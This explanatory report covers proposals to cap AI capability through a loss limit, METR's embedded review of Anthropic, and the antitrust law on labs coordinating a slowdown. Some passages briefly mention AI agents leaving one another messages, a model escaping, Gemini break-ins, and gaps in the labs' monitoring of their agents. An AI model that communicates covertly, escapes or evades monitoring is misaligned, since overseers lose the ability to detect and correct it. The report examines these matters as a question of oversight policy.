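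Stein-Perlman considers loss very easy to game. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that a lab could game loss without much difficulty if it tried. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would most likely notice flagrant cases and that labs could amend the standard over time. That expectation is reasonable if the labs mostly want the limit to work, but less reassuring if one of them wants an excuse to keep going.

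### What builds up under a limit

Under a limit on finished models, researchers can still find better ways to train the next one. The unused methods create an overhang, which is progress that a lab can release quickly when the limit ends. Suppose all labs stop at 0.70 for a year while their researchers keep making discoveries at METR's 2026 rate. When the limit is lifted, a lab that needs four months to train a model could go straight to about 0.54, sixteen months after the limit began. Without the limit, it would have got there in twelve months. The limit gives the world an extra year to prepare before labs pass 0.70, but only four extra months before they reach 0.54, and the world then has four months to deal with a year's progress.

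The overhang might be smaller than this, because labs would not have the stronger models to help with their research. But a lab could break the agreement and release the overhang early, or spies or departing employees could carry the methods to a lab that never agreed to wait. Stein-Perlman expects that the pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole the methods. If gw's account of OpenAI's 2026 models is right, a smaller overhang has already been released this way, when OpenAI put out two years of stalled pretraining work within about six months.

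Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If labs move computing power from capabilities research to safety research, they can move it back. If they delay releases, they build up capable models that only their own staff can use. Pachocki's proposal creates somewhat less overhang than a limit on all capabilities would, because labs can keep improving their models after pretraining. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time does good. Governments could also lift a limit gradually, or not at all.

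They also see the freedom to keep improving models after pretraining as the proposal's main weakness. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's base models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then most likely build even more capable ones without crossing the limit on loss. They conclude that the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though less good than the alternatives. They would like it much more if labs also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

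Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power; his second choice is a mandatory delay before labs use new models. Kaplan's figures weaken the case for limiting the size of a training run, but not necessarily the case for limiting research as a whole, since he considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Manheim would first halt all training until the labs agree on rules. A halt avoids arguments about how to measure progress, but it would require more of the labs than the other proposals, and Amodei opposes it.

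### What an evaluator inside a lab can check

Checking a limit on loss requires someone who can look inside the labs, because outsiders never see most base models. The labs prefer to use embedded evaluators for this. METR's stay at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 is the fullest example so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describe its terms. METR was studying how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, not enforcing a limit, so the last column of the table lists what enforcement would probably add to those terms.

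| | METR at Anthropic | What checking a limit on loss would need |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | A continuous presence, since a lab can start a training run at any time |
| Access | About 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, but no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models | Training code, data and unreleased base models |
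| Money | No payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Funding that doesn't depend on the lab |
| Publication | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | The right to report a breach |
| Powers | To study and report | Someone able to act on a report |

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress was 1.9 times as fast, though other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

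Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from properly assessing these conclusions. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether METR's findings depended on them, and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to protect.

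Critics can't see the evidence, so they have to argue from public data. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's made a similar jump in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, and AI's help with research may explain much less of that jump. The redacted material might refute this, but METR couldn't use it in public. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

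Outside access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence that the figure was below two than the company had.

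In its November review of the report's section on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, even if those models had already crossed the company's threshold. A month earlier, METR had reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that this risk was also low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also helped test OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found gaps.

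These reviews show that evaluators can work inside a lab and still publish conclusions the lab does not like, but not that they could enforce a limit. METR's staff could not halt a training run, and without unrestricted access to unreleased models, they would have struggled to find out whether one had exceeded a limit.

### Verification and the state of the race

Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic had made the opposite choice when it redacted METR's evidence. Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate, strongly suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld information in early November that was close to what it published in early December, after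 OpenAI had published first. That would fit an assurance game, in which a lab finds it easier to be open once a rival has taken the risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models on different text, so the two published curves show outsiders how fast each company is improving but not which is ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this is good enough to begin with, but a common limit requires scores that mean the same thing for every lab. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text. Once every lab used it, though, rivals could learn how far ahead or behind they were from the same score that proved a lab was below the limit. Models of AI races suggest that this knowledge can lead competitors to take more risk.

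An evaluator could reduce the problem by testing each base model privately and announcing only whether it was within the limit. Rivals would learn much less from this than from a published curve. The public would have to trust the evaluator's word, as it does with METR's redacted evidence, so the evaluator would need the right to announce a breach without the lab's permission. Even a yes or no would become revealing near the end. If several labs were waiting just short of 0.70, each would know that its rivals were probably close too, with better methods ready to use, and each would want to start training as soon as someone declared the milestone met.

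## Is it legal for competing labs to agree to slow down?

Common limits like those Pachocki proposed would require competitors to agree to hold back their products. Under American law, such an agreement would probably be illegal unless Congress exempted it, even if every lab wanted to prevent a disaster. Labs have much more freedom to share safety information, develop common tests or slow down on their own.

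### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They condemn some kinds outright ("per se"), without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

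A joint promise to delay a product limits output, even if the motive is good, because customers get less than competition would have given them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, writing that so many ordinary products can cause serious harm that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry has to persuade Congress.

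Courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement outright. Felstead gives the example of college sports, where teams can't compete without common rules, and notes that judges may also hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement. Labs could argue that a slowdown agreement is unfamiliar. It would be difficult to argue that they need one to compete, since they already sell models without any agreement on pace.

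Private parties can sue too, and they can recover three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that an illegal slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. The loss would be $120 million, which triples to $360 million in damages. A court could make any one of the companies pay all of it.

### What counts as an agreement?

A court can infer an illegal agreement between competitors from what they said and did, even if they signed nothing. But companies may watch one another and independently make the same choice. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence included a chief executive's public remark suggesting that moving in would not be right. The Supreme Court held that the complaint could not go forward,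 because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

Courts therefore look for more than matching behaviour, such as a sacrifice that would make no sense for a company acting alone. This could count against labs that slow down at the same time, since a lab that holds back alone usually loses business. A lab would be safer if it could point to its own reason for slowing down, such as fear of being sued after a break-in.

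Legal limits on promises between competitors also make it harder for labs to cooperate in an assurance game, because exchanging promises is the obvious way for them to gain confidence in one another.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

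Two cases suggest how this might apply to AI. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. An agreement to withdraw unsafe models would resemble the first case. A cap on capability is harder to defend, because it would keep the best products off the market.

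### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing incident reports carries the least legal risk, because each lab remains free to build and sell what it likes. If OpenAI had warned other labs in May that its agents were leaving one another messages, those labs could have checked their own tests, and no customer would have lost anything. Felstead warns that details such as planned release dates could help rivals coordinate their business decisions, but a lab can leave those out and still describe how a model escaped.

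A common testing standard is nearly as safe legally if each lab decides independently what to do with the results. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models without a special exemption. But incumbents can use standards to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. Labs would risk a similar complaint if they designed a test that only the largest companies could afford.

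A joint norm against training on chains of thought is legally riskier because it restricts how labs make their models, though it doesn't limit how many they sell or how capable those models are. A court would probably use the rule of reason, and the labs could argue that customers gain from products whose behaviour they can check. Opponents could reply that the labs had agreed to give up a method that might make their models better. The Frontier Model Forum's existing advice leaves each company so much discretion that it is hard to enforce but relatively easy to defend in court. A binding ban on latent reasoning would be harder to defend, because it could keep cheaper models off the market.

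A joint cap on capability carries the most legal risk. If the leading labs agreed not to train a base model with a log-perplexity below 0.70, customers would have to wait for better models, and no lab could win them over by offering one sooner. A judge could treat the agreement as a plain limit on output and never consider whether it made anyone safer.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's name within SpaceX) in a federal court in California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, which they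 say would make subscriptions worth less.

The main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the public replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day. The subscribers also trace the coordination back to the July statement by lab employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

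The subscribers' evidence looks weak, based on what is public so far. The posts named no speed, date or product, and *Twombly* requires more than compatible public statements. Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which he would be unlikely to write if he had already made a deal. American law generally protects companies that petition the government together, as the labs did in the July statement. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which may be hard because the labs kept releasing better models all autumn.

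Public statements can still expose a company to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case accusing Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using an investor call to invite its main rival to end a price war. The FTC can act against such an invitation even if nobody accepts it. If the subscribers' case goes far enough for them to obtain internal documents, private messages between the labs could matter much more than the posts. As of early December, no ruling in the subscribers' case appears to be public.

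### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

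These positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman was talking about work that gives the public confidence in a lab's safety, and a lab can invite evaluators in or improve its monitoring without asking a competitor. Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress across several labs, and those limits carry the legal risk. A waiver that covers only conversations might not be enough for them, because the labs would also need permission to act on what they agreed.

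In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The following month the administration called their effort "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the leading companies from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which is not what Amodei had asked for in public.

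In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the *Professional Engineers* decision, and thought that accepting such trade-offs would invite similar arguments for many other political goals. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber published selected replies and not a full count, so they are more useful for their reasoning than as a poll.

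### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all of them hold back related research. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and the developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

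Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set this up, which Felstead assesses under American law:

| Version | Why other labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low if each lab really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | They signed a contract with one another | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each signed a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain |
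| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders it | None for a pause the law requires |

The first version is easy to defend legally but gives a lab little assurance, since a rival can ignore public pressure. A contract would give more assurance but is the easiest to challenge in court.

Labs could get a contract's reliability by each signing with a mutual auditor instead of with each other, but courts can treat separate contracts with the same middleman as a single agreement if each company signs because it knows the others will. Each lab would promise to stop when another lab's model failed, so one company's failed test would halt another company's output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would at least give the labs a respectable argument for the rule of reason.

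### Legal routes to coordination

Labs can make separate public pledges. These are legally safest when they depend on facts about the lab's own models, such as a failed test. A promise to slow down if two named competitors do the same is closer to an offer, and a public acceptance could complete the agreement. OpenAI's charter shows how easily a pledge can turn into an agreement. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to the help.

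Standards bodies offer some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to organisations while they develop standards. Those that notify the government can also limit damages to actual losses, which would reduce the $360 million in the earlier example to $120 million. The law covers joint research and testing well but excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it probably wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that are short, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

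Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged the agencies to include clear safe harbours for AI safety and security. Even favourable guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

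An exemption passed by Congress could protect labs that agree to slow down. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks, or that agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI to reduce those risks. These risks include AI that improves itself dangerously and AI that becomes much harder for people to monitor, so the bill could protect a capability cap and perhaps a joint ban on latent reasoning.

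The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that anything other than safety was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose. A leading lab might struggle to prove this if the slowdown also protected its lead. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a plan that was likely to make the risks worse.

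The bill is more permissive in other ways. Companies have to give notice but don't need approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It also keeps the notices secret, so the public might not know that companies had agreed to a delay. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required notice to the FTC as well and let either agency remove the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (September 2026) that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

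A government mandate is the legally safest way for labs to slow down together, because companies that restrict output to obey a law don't violate antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, however, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from government employees gave the companies no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore probably not protect the labs if they used its regular meetings to agree on a slower pace.

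### A real obstacle or a convenient excuse?

Those who think antitrust law is a real obstacle can point to distillation, the practice of copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs. Chinese developers have done this to American models, and the American labs badly want to work together against it but say they can't. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites his testimony and adds that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. Its writers helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff and Banks bill, so they have a stake in the argument.

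The example is persuasive because the labs would profit from stopping distillation and have no obvious reason to invent an obstacle. But that profit also gives them a commercial interest in an exemption. Google, which publicly supports the bill, praised it for helping companies share threat intelligence and work on common standards, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

On the other side, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead agrees that courts would probably uphold most such work, but he thinks uncertainty still deters labs, because a cautious company may decide that even a case it would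 win isn't worth the expense.

Antitrust law is the weakest excuse for not doing things a lab can do alone. It did not stop Google from disclosing Gemini's break-ins in July, and it doesn't stop any lab from publishing its monitorability scores or delaying its own model. It is a much better reason not to sign a joint cap. For cases in between, a lab could send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter. An unfavourable answer would support the lab's complaint about the law, and a favourable one would give it less reason to wait.
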